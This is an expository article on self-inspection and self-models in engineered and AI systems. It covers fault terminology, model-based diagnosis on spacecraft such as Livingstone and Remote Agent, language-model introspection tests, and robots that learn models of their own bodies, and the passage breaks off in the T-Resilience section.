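# Self-Inspection in AI Systems: Models of Their Own Failures and the Limits of Introspection

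## Self-models, failures and graceful degradation

Self-inspection is any process a machine uses to gather information about itself, from reading a sensor on one of its parts to examining its own logs. Many such machines also have a self-model, an internal representation of their own parts, abilities or behaviour that they use to act or to report. Engineers have put self-models into spacecraft and robots since at least the 1990s so that the machines can keep working when something breaks. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have added another use for self-models, because people want to ask these systems what they are doing and why, and to rely on the answers.

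BepiColombo, a European-Japanese spacecraft launched in 2018, provides a recent example of the older use. On November 21, 2026, it began a planned 37-minute thruster burn so that Mercury could capture it. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when controllers regained contact after a scheduled gap, they found the probe in safe mode, a protective state in which a spacecraft stops all non-essential activity after it meets unexpected conditions. A software fault had cut the burn short at roughly 77 percent of the planned change in velocity. Mercury still captured the probe, and the release of its two science orbiters stayed on schedule for December 9.

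The probe's onboard software put it in a safe state, and people on the ground worked out what had gone wrong. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for fully autonomous missions, which must detect and compensate for faults without human help.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, because nobody observes a fault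 as such. Someone has to infer it from its effects, and this inference is diagnosis. A bug in a routine that never runs is a dormant fault, and many errors never reach the outside of the system. On BepiColombo, the fault was a defect in the software, the error was whatever wrong state the defect produced on board, and the failure was the short burn.

Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain that repeats at each level of a machine. A fault, when activated, causes an error, the error propagates and causes a failure, and the failure of one component causes a fault in the larger system around it. If a rover's radio dies, the radio has failed, but the rover only has a fault, meaning a defect in a part, which may or may not make the rover itself fail. Engineers call the different ways a part can fail its failure modes. A valve can stick open or stick shut,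 for example, and these two failure modes usually call for opposite responses.

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced but safe function after a fault instead of stopping or failing outright. Avižienis and colleagues give slow, limited and emergency service as examples of degraded modes. Two Mars missions were in such a state in November 2026, with their science paused, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). The Perseverance rover had lost both its relay radios and was communicating with Earth directly. The Odyssey orbiter's instruments were off while engineers tested a reaction wheel that had stopped spinning.

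The usual measure of how much protection a technique gives is coverage, the probability that the technique works given that the fault has occurred. Coverage falls short when the fault-handling code has bugs, or when the faults that occur differ from the ones the designers assumed, for instance when two supposedly independent units fail together. Avižienis and colleagues note that even when a technique works, a system that silently compensates for each broken unit may conceal the steady loss of its spares until none remain. They add that the protective mechanisms need protection themselves. This applies to self-inspection too, because a machine that inspects itself runs the inspection on parts that may be broken.

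### The loop from symptom to response

The engineering methods share a loop. The system monitors itself through sensors or logs and compares the readings with its self-model's predictions. If the two disagree, it diagnoses the problem by looking for a fault that would explain the difference. Then it chooses a response, such as retrying, switching to a spare part, running in a reduced mode or calling for help. The loop repeats with predictions that include the effects of the response.

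*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) applies the same loop to a program's own reasoning instead of hardware. Its system, MIDCA, has a lower loop that deals with the world and an upper loop that monitors the lower one. The upper loop's self-model is a triple (S, A, ω). S is the set of possible "mental states", each a list of seven variables such as the current goal, the current plan and the latest explanation. A is the set of reasoning steps, and ω is a function that takes a state and a step and gives the next state. The upper loop uses ω to form expectations, for example that memory should contain a goal before a planning step and a plan after it.

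The worked example is a gardening agent that must remove weeds and preserve native plants. Its model of spraying omits the fact that herbicide also kills nearby plants. When the agent sprays a weed and a native plant dies, the lower loop detects a discrepancy. The agent then runs its explanation step, which produces nothing. This violates an expectation in the upper loop that the step will produce an explanation whenever there is a discrepancy. The upper loop retrieves a stored pattern that explains this kind of failure and sets a goal to learn the missing knowledge.

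As written, the expectation is only that an explanation exists, so a wrong explanation would pass the check. Cox and colleagues themselves warn that reasoning about reasoning adds significant overhead and does not solve every problem.

### What makes a model causal

Diagnosis and response both need a particular kind of model, which an invented example can illustrate. A rover's camera keeps resetting. The log covers many hours, and the voltage was low in half of them. The camera reset in 40 percent of the low-voltage hours and in 10 percent of the others. In symbols, P(reset | low voltage) = 0.4, where the bar means "given that we observe".

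The same figures fit at least two explanations. The more natural one is that a weak battery lowers the voltage, and low voltage resets the camera. The other is that cold causes both the low voltage and the resets. Suppose half the hours are cold, and cold weakens the battery, so that the voltage is low in 80 percent of cold hours and 20 percent of warm ones. Suppose cold also loosens a connector, which resets the camera in half of all cold hours whatever the voltage. Then 80 percent of low-voltage hours are cold, so the camera resets in 40 percent of them (0.8 × 0.5). Only 20 percent of normal-voltage hours are cold, so it resets in 10 percent of those (0.2 × 0.5). The log of voltages and resets would therefore be the same under either explanation.

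The two explanations predict different results when someone intervenes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(reset | do(raise voltage)) is the reset rate if someone forced the voltage up, say by switching in a spare battery, and left everything else alone. If the chain is right, the rate drops to 0.1. If the connector is the cause, the rate stays at 0.25, the rover's average all along.

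A causal model can be used to answer questions of this second sort because it predicts what would change if someone altered a given part, whereas a purely statistical model records only what tends to occur together. A causal model also specifies the direction of each effect. In either story, observing a reset raises the probability of low voltage from 50 to 80 percent, but forcing the camera to reset would not change the voltage. A longer log of the same two quantities would not help the rover choose between the stories, but a thermometer or a brief trial of the spare battery would.

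### Where the idea came from

Minsky's 1965 essay *Matter, Mind and Models* gives an early account of machines that model themselves. Minsky defines an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A. So a model is good or bad only relative to the questions B wants to answer. For example, a robot's battery gauge is a decent self-model for deciding whether to drive another hour, but not for explaining anything about its camera.

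Minsky found no paradox in a machine that contains a complete model of itself, even though the model would have to contain a model, and so on. An abstract computer can print out its entire description and still have capacity left for other work, including calculating from that description what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because the analysis consists of further steps and "it would never get past the first". Given enough memory, though, it can examine a recorded earlier state in every detail. Minsky also concluded that the strength of a machine's convictions about its own nature is evidence only about its self-model, which matters when judging any machine's testimony about itself.

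A machine could hold a perfect description of itself and behave exactly as if it had none. Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), illustrates this problem with a canoeist who capsizes and later works out that leaning downstream would have prevented it. The reflection is useless if the canoeist cannot remember what happened just before capsizing, or if it does not change what they do on the next run. A reflective system therefore needs information about its own behaviour and a way for its conclusions to change that behaviour.

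Smith built a programming language, 3-LISP, in which a program can obtain a description of its own execution at any point. The description contains the current values of the program's variables and the work that remains. If the program changes the description and then resumes, the execution follows the changed version. Smith acknowledged that 3-LISP falls short of a language for describing oneself, because a program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3 but cannot state that x is 3.

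Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), turned the requirement into a definition. A reflective system is one that is "about itself in a causally connected way". In Maes's example, a program steers a robot arm. If something pushes the arm, the program's record of its position changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves. Maes infers that a causally connected system always has an accurate representation of itself. That holds where the self-representation is the very code that runs the system, as in 3-LISP, because there is no separate description to keep consistent with the code. But such code has to be both efficient to run and easy to reason about, and these demands often conflict. The alternative is a separate set of statements about the system, for example that a computation must finish within a certain time. These are easier to reason with,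 but something must keep them consistent with the system's behaviour, and Maes left open how far that could be achieved. The guarantee is weaker still for a physical arm, because the connection depends on sensors and motors that can break.

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, show how a self-description can be true but useless. Their imaginary robot, JP-B4, is leaking oil. Its rule for any leaking robot is to find it, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 is given the belief "I am leaking oil", it will search for a robot called "I" and presumably report that it cannot find one. For a symbol such as "I" to represent the system to itself, it must have the right links to the machinery that produces action.

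John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wanted robots to have facts about their own thinking as well as their bodies. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) starts to develop a logical language for such facts. One of its main uses is to let a robot conclude that nothing in its memory settles a question and that it must look outside. McCarthy distinguishes introspective knowledge as knowledge that is observable to the system that has it. No programs had much of it at the time. *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (McCarthy, 2004) lists what a self-aware system might track, starting with battery level and available memory and going on to what the system knows and does not know.

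McCarthy also proposed that a robot keep a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, found 36 designs that keep such a record. They found that the designers often started afresh from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems. They also found that the field has no shared benchmarks, which makes it hard to say which of the 36 works best.

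### Written, learned and direct self-knowledge

A machine can get its self-knowledge from a model that its designers wrote. Engineers list the parts, the connections between them and how each can fail, as they did for Remote Agent, the NASA software that controlled a spacecraft for a time in 1999. People can read and correct a written model, and it can cover faults that have never happened, but it will not include faults that nobody thought of.

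A machine can also learn a model from experience by issuing commands and recording what follows. A learned model can adapt when the machine changes, for example after damage. But it needs data, and a machine that watches without experimenting can mistake the cold connector for a weak battery.

A system can also read its internal states directly, for example through a voltage sensor or a program's access to its own variables. Such a reading is current and specific, but 24 volts means little without an expected value to compare it with, and the sensor may be faulty. Practical systems tend to combine these sources.

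Introspection here means self-inspection in which a system's report depends causally on the internal state it describes and is not inferred from outward behaviour. A rover introspects if it reports a weak battery based on its voltage sensor, but not if it infers the weak battery from its slow wheels, as a bystander could. A system has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with access to the same inputs and outputs lacks. Introspection doesn't guarantee privileged access, because a report may depend on an internal state that outsiders could have worked out anyway.

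### How a language model computes

It is much less obvious which internal states a language model could report. The model takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Current models are far larger.

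A layer's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from input to input. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how each layer transforms what it receives, and they ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers questions.

At each token's position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer reads this sum and adds its own result to it. In a common design, a layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, in proportions that depend on the content. A small network then processes each position separately. With h for the residual stream, the two steps are

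h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + network(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces every answer this way, including answers to questions about itself. Later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, so in one sense a model always has access to its own activations, but what it says about itself may or may not draw on them.

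Because each layer adds its output to the activations, a researcher can change them by adding a vector too. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes the activations towards some concept or behaviour. One common way to compute it is to take the average activations on texts that involve the concept and subtract the average on texts that do not. The researcher then replaces h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength, and sees how the output changes. This is a do-operation, as in the rover example, on an internal state. It also allows a test of introspection called concept injection, in which researchers add the pattern of a known concept and ask the model whether it notices anything. Since they know which concept they added, they know in advance what a correct report would contain.

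## Diagnosing faults with a written model of the system's parts

Engineers who write a self-model for a machine by hand often start with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure that the US military formalised in the late 1940s. For each part of the design, they list the ways it can fail, what would cause each failure, how to detect it and what to do about it. In many versions, they also score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first.

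Spacecraft builders can turn such a list into onboard software fairly directly, with a rule and a response for each signal. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes such a scheme, proposed for the rover of Japan's Martian Moons eXploration mission, which is meant to drive on the moon Phobos. The scheme is based on an exhaustive failure analysis and is intended to let the rover correct faults in its mobility system without help from the ground.

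*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends FMEA to AI systems and includes a table of twelve failure modes. Four of them appear below in shortened form, after an invented hardware entry for comparison.

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power switch stuck open | Worn contact | Device stays off after an "on" command | Use a spare switch |
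| Overconfidence | Poor estimates of uncertainty | Errors made with high confidence | Recalibrate; abstain or ask a person |
| Tool failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Spike in tool errors, longer runs | Health monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Corrupted or outdated memory | Stored items that never expire | Stale information in use, repeated unsupported assertions | Filter new entries, let old ones decay |
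| Information loss between AI agents | Repeated summarising | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Structured messages with source excerpts |

The AI entries are vaguer than the hardware one, and some failures don't belong to any single part. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed on its own. Partly for this reason, Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it.

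An FMEA table lists the symptoms of each fault, but a machine diagnosing itself has to work from symptoms back to faults, and several faults often share a symptom. Faults can also combine. A spacecraft with 80 parts has 3,160 possible pairs of broken parts and more than 82,000 triples, too many to write a row for each. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, list the simplifications that traditional flight software relies on, such as assuming that only one thing breaks at a time or ignoring interactions between subsystems. They argue that these simplifications can make the software brittle or grossly inefficient, which is one reason missions needed so many human operators.

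### From a contradiction to a diagnosis

In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published methods for working backwards from symptoms without listing the combinations in advance. Engineers describe how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect. A general-purpose program then looks for sets of parts which, if broken, would remove the contradiction between this description and the sensor readings. This is consistency-based diagnosis. In Reiter's version, a diagnosis is a set of parts Δ such that

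description + observations + "every part outside Δ works"

contains no contradiction, and such that taking any part out of Δ would bring the contradiction back.

In an invented example, a rover's battery powers a camera through switch 1 and a radio through switch 2. The computer has commanded both switches to close. The radio works, but the camera does not.

The program first predicts that the camera should be on if the battery, switch 1 and the camera all work. The camera is off, so at least one of the three must be broken. This makes {battery, switch 1, camera} a conflict, which is a set of parts that cannot all be working.

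The working radio rules out a battery fault only if the model also limits what faulty parts can do. If the model describes only healthy parts, a broken battery that powers the radio but not the camera would fit everything observed. The engineers therefore have to add that a radio cannot run without power and that a switch cannot generate it. With these rules, the working radio implies that the battery is delivering power, and the conflict shrinks to {switch 1, camera}.

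A diagnosis must contain at least one part from every conflict. Here the smallest candidates are {switch 1} and {camera}. If the radio were dead too, there would be two conflicts, {battery, switch 1, camera} and {battery, switch 2, radio}. The battery belongs to both, so a battery fault alone could explain both failures. If the battery were working, each conflict would have to include another faulty part, which gives four possible pairs, such as switch 1 and the radio.

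To rank the candidates, the program needs to know how often each part fails. Suppose that switch 1 has a 1 percent chance of being broken and the camera a 0.2 percent chance, and that the two fail independently. Bayes' rule gives

P(diagnosis | observations) ∝ P(observations | diagnosis) × P(diagnosis)

Either fault guarantees a dead camera, so only the prior probabilities matter:

- switch 1 alone: 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.00998
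- camera alone: 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.00198
- both: 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002

Dividing each by their sum, 0.01198, gives about 83 percent for the switch, 17 percent for the camera and a fraction of a percent for both.

A real spacecraft has too many combinations to score them all, so programs generate the most probable ones first. The University of Washington's *Using the simple cost model for MI* gives a convenient way to do this. Each fault has a cost, −log(p(fault) / p(most likely mode)), and the cost of a diagnosis is the sum of the costs of its faults. A diagnosis with a lower cost is always more probable. With natural logarithms, the broken switch has a cost of 4.6, the broken camera 6.2 and the two together 10.8.

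Adding costs this way is valid only if the faults are independent. A power surge that damages both the switch and the camera would make the double fault much more likely than the sum implies. Pan and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems, where agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

### Choosing a test

The rover could act on a diagnosis that is 83 percent likely, or it could look for a test that distinguishes the two remaining explanations. It could measure the voltage on the wire between switch 1 and the camera, which is dead if the switch has failed and live if only the camera has failed. Measuring the battery's voltage or toggling switch 2 would not help, because each would give the same result under both explanations.

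De Kleer and Williams proposed choosing the measurement that would leave the least uncertainty on average, measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. If we ignore the tiny chance of a double fault, the entropy over the rover's possible faults is 0.65 bits before the reading and zero after it.

That wire may not have a sensor, though, because sensors add weight, and Muscettola and colleagues point out that they are often less reliable than the hardware they monitor. The rover may have to act to find out more, for example by powering the camera through a spare switch. If the camera comes on, switch 1 was at fault, and the camera is already working again.

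*Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) treats active diagnosis as a planning problem: finding a sequence of actions that will tell ambiguous faults apart. These actions can be risky because the spacecraft performs them while something is broken. *AI Space Cortex* describes a planner that chooses movements to distinguish actuator faults from sensor faults while limiting the probability of unsafe motion. In tests on a free-floating spacecraft simulator, the planner isolated faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably than passive or greedy methods.

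### Livingstone

Livingstone, a program that NASA researchers developed in the mid-1990s, used a single model both to work out what state a spacecraft was in and to find a way to recover from faults. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, represent each part as a set of modes with transitions between them. For example, the electronics that drive a valve can be on, off, resettable or failed. A working part follows its nominal transition, and each failure is another transition with its own probability. The model also includes repairs, as commands that return a part from a failure mode to a normal one. It describes behaviour in coarse terms, such as whether a valve is open or closed, so that small modelling errors do not produce false diagnoses.

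Livingstone had two main functions. Mode identification started from the likely previous states and the latest commands, and looked for the most probable set of transitions, one for each part, that fitted the new readings. Mode reconfiguration used the same model to search for the most economical commands that would put the spacecraft into the desired configuration in the next step, assuming nothing else broke.

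The same search algorithm served both functions. It tried candidates starting with the most probable diagnosis or the command that used the fewest resources. When a candidate contradicted the model, the algorithm identified the part that caused the contradiction and skipped every other candidate that contained it.

Williams and Nayak illustrate this with Cassini, a Saturn probe then under construction. Its two main engines were fed through latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which can change state only once and need much more power. Suppose the left engine overheats and stops giving the required thrust. Livingstone should identify the failure and then find the way to supply the right engine that uses the fewest resources, which is to fire two pyro valves and open the remaining latch valves. Nobody has to write this response in advance, because it follows from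 the model of the valves and pipes.

In a simulation based on Cassini's arrival at Saturn, the model covered 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows as many as 10⁴³ combinations of modes. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 candidates to identify the fault and between 4 and 20 to find a recovery. No search took much more than six seconds on a workstation of the time. Usually two or three explanations remained because the spacecraft had too few sensors to distinguish them.

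### Remote Agent takes control of Deep Space 1

Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology, as part of Remote Agent. Remote Agent's planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, and its executive issued commands to carry it out. If something went wrong, the executive could query Livingstone for a way to recover.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes the test in which Remote Agent took control of the DS1 probe in May 1999. The probe had a 20 MHz processor and 128 MB of memory. Remote Agent could use 32 MB of that memory and up to 45 percent of the processor's time, and ground controllers could disable it with a single command. The planned faults were all simulated, but they looked real to the software. They included a camera switch stuck on, a communication failure on the data bus and a thruster valve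 stuck closed.

A two-day test began on the morning of Monday, May 17. Remote Agent could not turn the camera off because of the simulated switch fault, so it made a new plan that left the camera on. It then photographed asteroids for navigation and started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised Remote Agent had not stopped the engine when it should have. Plan execution seemed stuck, but the telemetry indicated the software was otherwise healthy. The team used low-level commands to gather more information and then ended the test, with about 70 percent of its objectives met.

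By late that afternoon, they had traced the problem to a timing bug in Remote Agent's own executive. The executive ran several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. It lacked a critical section, a stretch of code that only one thread may run at a time. If two threads reached a certain point in the wrong order, each would wait indefinitely for a signal from the other. On the ground, the threads had passed that point thousands of times without getting stuck.

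Livingstone's model does not seem to have covered the executive, the software that failed. Livingstone inferred the spacecraft's state from the executive's commands and from monitors on the hardware and flight software, so it relied on the executive for information. A simple timer could have detected that the command to stop the engine was late, but to explain the delay, Livingstone would have needed a model of the executive's threads and what each was waiting for. It would also have needed another way to carry out its recoveries, because the executive, which was stuck, was the program that issued commands.

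The team prepared a six-hour test of the remaining objectives and tried it overnight along with a fix for the bug. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new test but declined to send up the fix, because they thought it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in such a short run. On Friday, the new test went well until other software on the probe failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's startup sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched reality. The mismatch was harmless, and the two runs together met all of the objectives.

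This was good evidence that diagnosis and replanning from a model could run on a real spacecraft with very little computing power. It was weaker evidence about reliability, since the engineers had chosen the faults. Both unplanned problems involved software, and Livingstone diagnosed neither.

### A second flight

Livingstone 2 began running on the satellite Earth Observing One in September 2004. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes a test in which a camera cover was supposed to open, but a sensor kept reporting that it was not fully open. Livingstone 2 produced two possible explanations, a broken sensor or a cover stuck partway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a second sensor reported it fully closed. This left the broken sensor as the only explanation, because a stuck cover could not have closed.

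In another case, a reading indicated that a mechanism still had power when it should have been off, and it was never possible to tell whether the power supply was stuck or the sensor was faulty. Hayden and colleagues say ambiguous results like this were common.

The team had planned seventeen test scenarios, fifteen of them with a fault, and had run eight successfully when they wrote their report. They expected one of the others to fail because it had failed on the ground. In that test, the satellite turned a component on and off again so fast that the "on" reading never arrived. Livingstone 2 missed the fault because it assumes everything works until it receives evidence otherwise.

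The model covered only two imaging instruments and the data recorder, partly because the team had just a year and few resources. Livingstone 2 also could not act on its diagnoses. The team hoped to add this ability later, along with the ability to diagnose faults in the autonomy software itself. A software fault that Remote Agent could not diagnose had stopped it five years earlier.

### Was it worth the trouble?

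In *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis*, Kurien and R-Moreno (2008) asked why the expected benefits had not appeared. Their scepticism carries more weight than an outsider's because they had worked on both flights. In a later version, *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (Kurien and Moreno, 2010), they reported that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone for operations or flown another experiment with it, and that they knew of no project that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis in operations.

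One way to estimate the value of onboard diagnosis is to look back at a completed mission and work out the most that a perfect diagnosis and recovery system could have contributed. The next step is to list the events that must occur before a real system provides any value, and use these to estimate its expected benefit. Suppose a rover loses 30 days of a 1,000-day mission to faults. A perfect system could have saved at most 30 days, or 3 percent of the mission. If the model covers the faults behind half of the lost time, and the rover can repair the faults behind half of that time itself, the most it could save falls to 7.5 days. The mission still has to pay for writing and testing the model, and a wrong diagnosis could make things worse.

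Kurien and Moreno applied the method to the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, and used the result to identify which of their own assumptions had been wrong. The earlier paper draws a more general lesson: a technology's net effect on the customer's problems may differ from what people honestly expect based on its capabilities. Missions already had other ways to survive faults, so the value of a diagnosis system was only what it added to them.

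Deep Space 1 suggests how much work this approach could take. Nayak and colleagues found and fixed more than 800 bugs in Remote Agent in six months. Near the end, every fix required so much retesting that a review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. These figures cover all of Remote Agent, of which Livingstone was only one part.

Livingstone's style of model was also poorly suited to rovers. Dearden and Clancy point out that rover sensors produce continuous, noisy data, and that a rover's performance depends heavily on its surroundings. A wheel motor may draw more current because it is failing or because the rover is climbing a hill, and these causes are hard to distinguish with a model that has a few coarse categories.

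A cost-benefit analysis of past missions is less informative about missions that could not fly without onboard diagnosis. A probe that is out of contact for weeks, or that has only minutes to enter orbit, cannot wait for ground controllers to diagnose a fault.

### What spacecraft use now

Most fault handling in 2025 and 2026 still relies on limits and prepared responses. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) describes the European and American standards as pre-programmed tables that match events to actions. Europa Clipper, which launched in October 2024, has an onboard table of fault responses indexed by time. If no specific response applies, a spacecraft usually enters safe mode, and people on the ground diagnose the fault.

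NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice on April 4, 2025, during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, according to Pasadena Now's *JPL Engineers Restore NASA's Juno Spacecraft After Safe Mode Events at Jupiter* (2025). SciTechDaily reports that the probe rebooted its computer and behaved as intended, but its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

Losses like this are one reason for better diagnosis. Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* that current systems typically tolerate only single faults and that unnecessary safe modes hurt missions. In their simulation, a diagnosis program called MONSID identifies broken sensors and actuators, and another program checks whether enough working parts remain to control the spacecraft. If so, the spacecraft continues with reduced performance.

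MONSID uses constraint suspension, dropping the rules for one part at a time to see whether the rest of the model then agrees with the measurements. NASA describes a test in which engineers reversed a steering command on Athena, a six-wheeled development rover, so that one wheel turned right instead of left and dragged along the ground. The other five wheels compensated, the rover reached its goal and every reading stayed within limits, so a conventional limit check would have had trouble detecting the fault. MONSID detected it immediately because its model included how the six wheels should move together.

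The computing cost that held back Livingstone has also come down. Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System* (2026), do the expensive search on the ground. Their program, Mini-ME, works through all physically possible combinations of modes before launch and stores the results. In operation it only has to update a probability for each combination:

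B(S′) = η × P(o | S′) × Σ P(S′ | S, u) × B(S)

B(S) is the probability of the previous state S, and u is the latest command. The sum over all previous states predicts how likely the new state S′ is. The factor P(o | S′) corrects this prediction for the new observation o, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a simulation of a lunar rover's power system, Mini-ME correctly reported a higher load than expected when the researchers added an unplanned drain to the battery. They had set the probabilities and thresholds by hand from similar simulations, so this was a fairly easy test. Gomez and colleagues treat wide adoption as still to come.

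Model-based diagnosis has flown in space again since Kurien and Moreno's analysis. Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO* describes an 18-month experiment, begun in 2022, on a small satellite aboard the International Space Station, in which the company's software detected and diagnosed faults in the power system. This is the developer's own account of an experiment, not of routine use. *Space AI* (2025) recommends that spacecraft handle frequent, well-understood faults themselves and pass complex or ambiguous ones to people on the ground.

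### Parts that are missing from the model

Unlike an FMEA table, a model of correct behaviour can reveal faults that nobody listed. When MONSID's predictions first failed to match Athena's behaviour, the engineers suspected errors in the model. Further checks found real problems with the rover, including steering motors that had to go back to the manufacturer. But the program can only trace faults to the parts and connections included in the model.

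Investigators believe that Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 because a jolt from its deploying legs registered as a touchdown, and the lander shut off its engines about 40 metres above the surface. Hayden and colleagues argue that a model linking altitude to the leg sensors would have exposed the contradiction. That is plausible, but the mission's engineers already knew that the sensors could give false signals. They had written a requirement to ignore the sensors until the lander was low enough, but the software requirements omitted it. A diagnosis model would have helped only if someone had included the relevant constraint in it.

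Most of these models describe hardware, which leaves an especially large gap for software. *SatMend* (2026) proposes that language-model agents on the ground prepare software repairs, which satellites then apply on board. The paper points out that choosing a repair requires relating the evidence to what the software is supposed to do, and a list of valves and switches does not contain that information.

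A part missing from the model can also make the program confidently wrong. In the battery example, suppose the switch and the camera are fine, but the plug at the camera's end of the wire has come loose. The model treats the wire as perfect and doesn't include the plug. The rover measures the voltage near the switch and finds it normal, which rules out the switch. The program then raises its probability that the camera is broken from 17 to 100 percent.

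Livingstone 2's models included an "unknown fault" mode for cases like this. The mode doesn't specify how the part behaves, so it is consistent with almost any reading. Adding an unknown fault mode for the wire would stop the program from treating its diagnosis of the camera as certain, but the program still could not identify the loose plug or determine how to get the camera working again.

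## Robots that learn a model of their own bodies

A robot can avoid some of the gaps in a written self-model by learning the model from its own movements. It searches for a description of its body that accounts for its sensor readings as it moves. If a leg later breaks, the robot can repeat the process, even if nobody listed broken legs in advance.

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this in 2006 at Cornell University with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Earlier robots could recover from damage by physical trial and error, but needed hundreds or thousands of tests. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk so many, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". The researchers therefore wanted their robot to learn as much as possible from each movement.

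### Choosing the most informative movement

The software started with the number of body parts but not their arrangement, which could be any flat chain or tree. It then worked as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates 15 candidate body models, each a small physics simulation. It varies them at random and keeps the variants whose simulated tilt comes closest to the recorded one.
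3. It tries out possible next movements on all the candidates and picks the movement on which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot performs that movement. The software revises the candidates to fit all the data so far and discards those that fit badly.
5. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate model, searches in simulation for a gait that moves it forward, and runs that gait on the robot.

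The third step matters most. Suppose three candidate models predict tilts of 5, 6 and 5 degrees for one movement, and 2, 14 and 25 degrees for another. The first movement would barely distinguish them. If the robot makes the second movement and tilts by 13 degrees, the model that predicted 14 is clearly the best. De Kleer and Williams chose measurements for a similar reason, but their program already had a list of the parts and connections.

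In 30 trials, the method found the correct arrangement of parts 13 times. Two versions that made the same number of movements, but chose them at random, found it 7 and 8 times with similar computing effort. The robot could not check its models against its true structure, but disagreement among the candidate models was a rough guide to their error (a rank correlation of about 0.43). The researchers therefore used the best model from the trial whose candidates agreed most to make the robot walk.

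They then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 cm long. The software started again from its best model, and after 16 more movements its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 cm. The random versions were off by an average of 5.6 and 4.6 cm. With the revised model, the robot found a new gait and could move forward again.

This second problem was easier than the first because the software kept the arrangement of parts fixed and varied only their sizes. That works for a shortened leg, but none of the candidates would have directly represented a seized motor.

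### Recovering without a diagnosis

A damaged robot may not need to find out what broke in order to walk again. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) argue in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* that relearning a model of the whole body wastes effort on parts irrelevant to the task. They also point to the "reality gap", in which a gait that works in simulation may fail on the real robot even if the self-model is fairly accurate.

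A rival team tried its own version of Bongard's method on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each run took about 250 minutes, and the method didn't produce a working gait in any of the damage cases they tested. This suggests that the method is hard to scale up, but it is weak evidence about the method in general, because the team used its own implementation on a more complicated robot and did only five runs per case.

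Their alternative, T-Resilience, keeps the self-model of the undamaged robot and learns where it no longer applies. If a leg breaks, a gait that barely uses that leg should still work roughly as the old model predicts. The software improves a population of 100 gaits in simulation, and from time to time it picks one at random and runs it on the real robot for three seconds. It records the gap

gap = | distance predicted by the self-model − distance measured on the robot |

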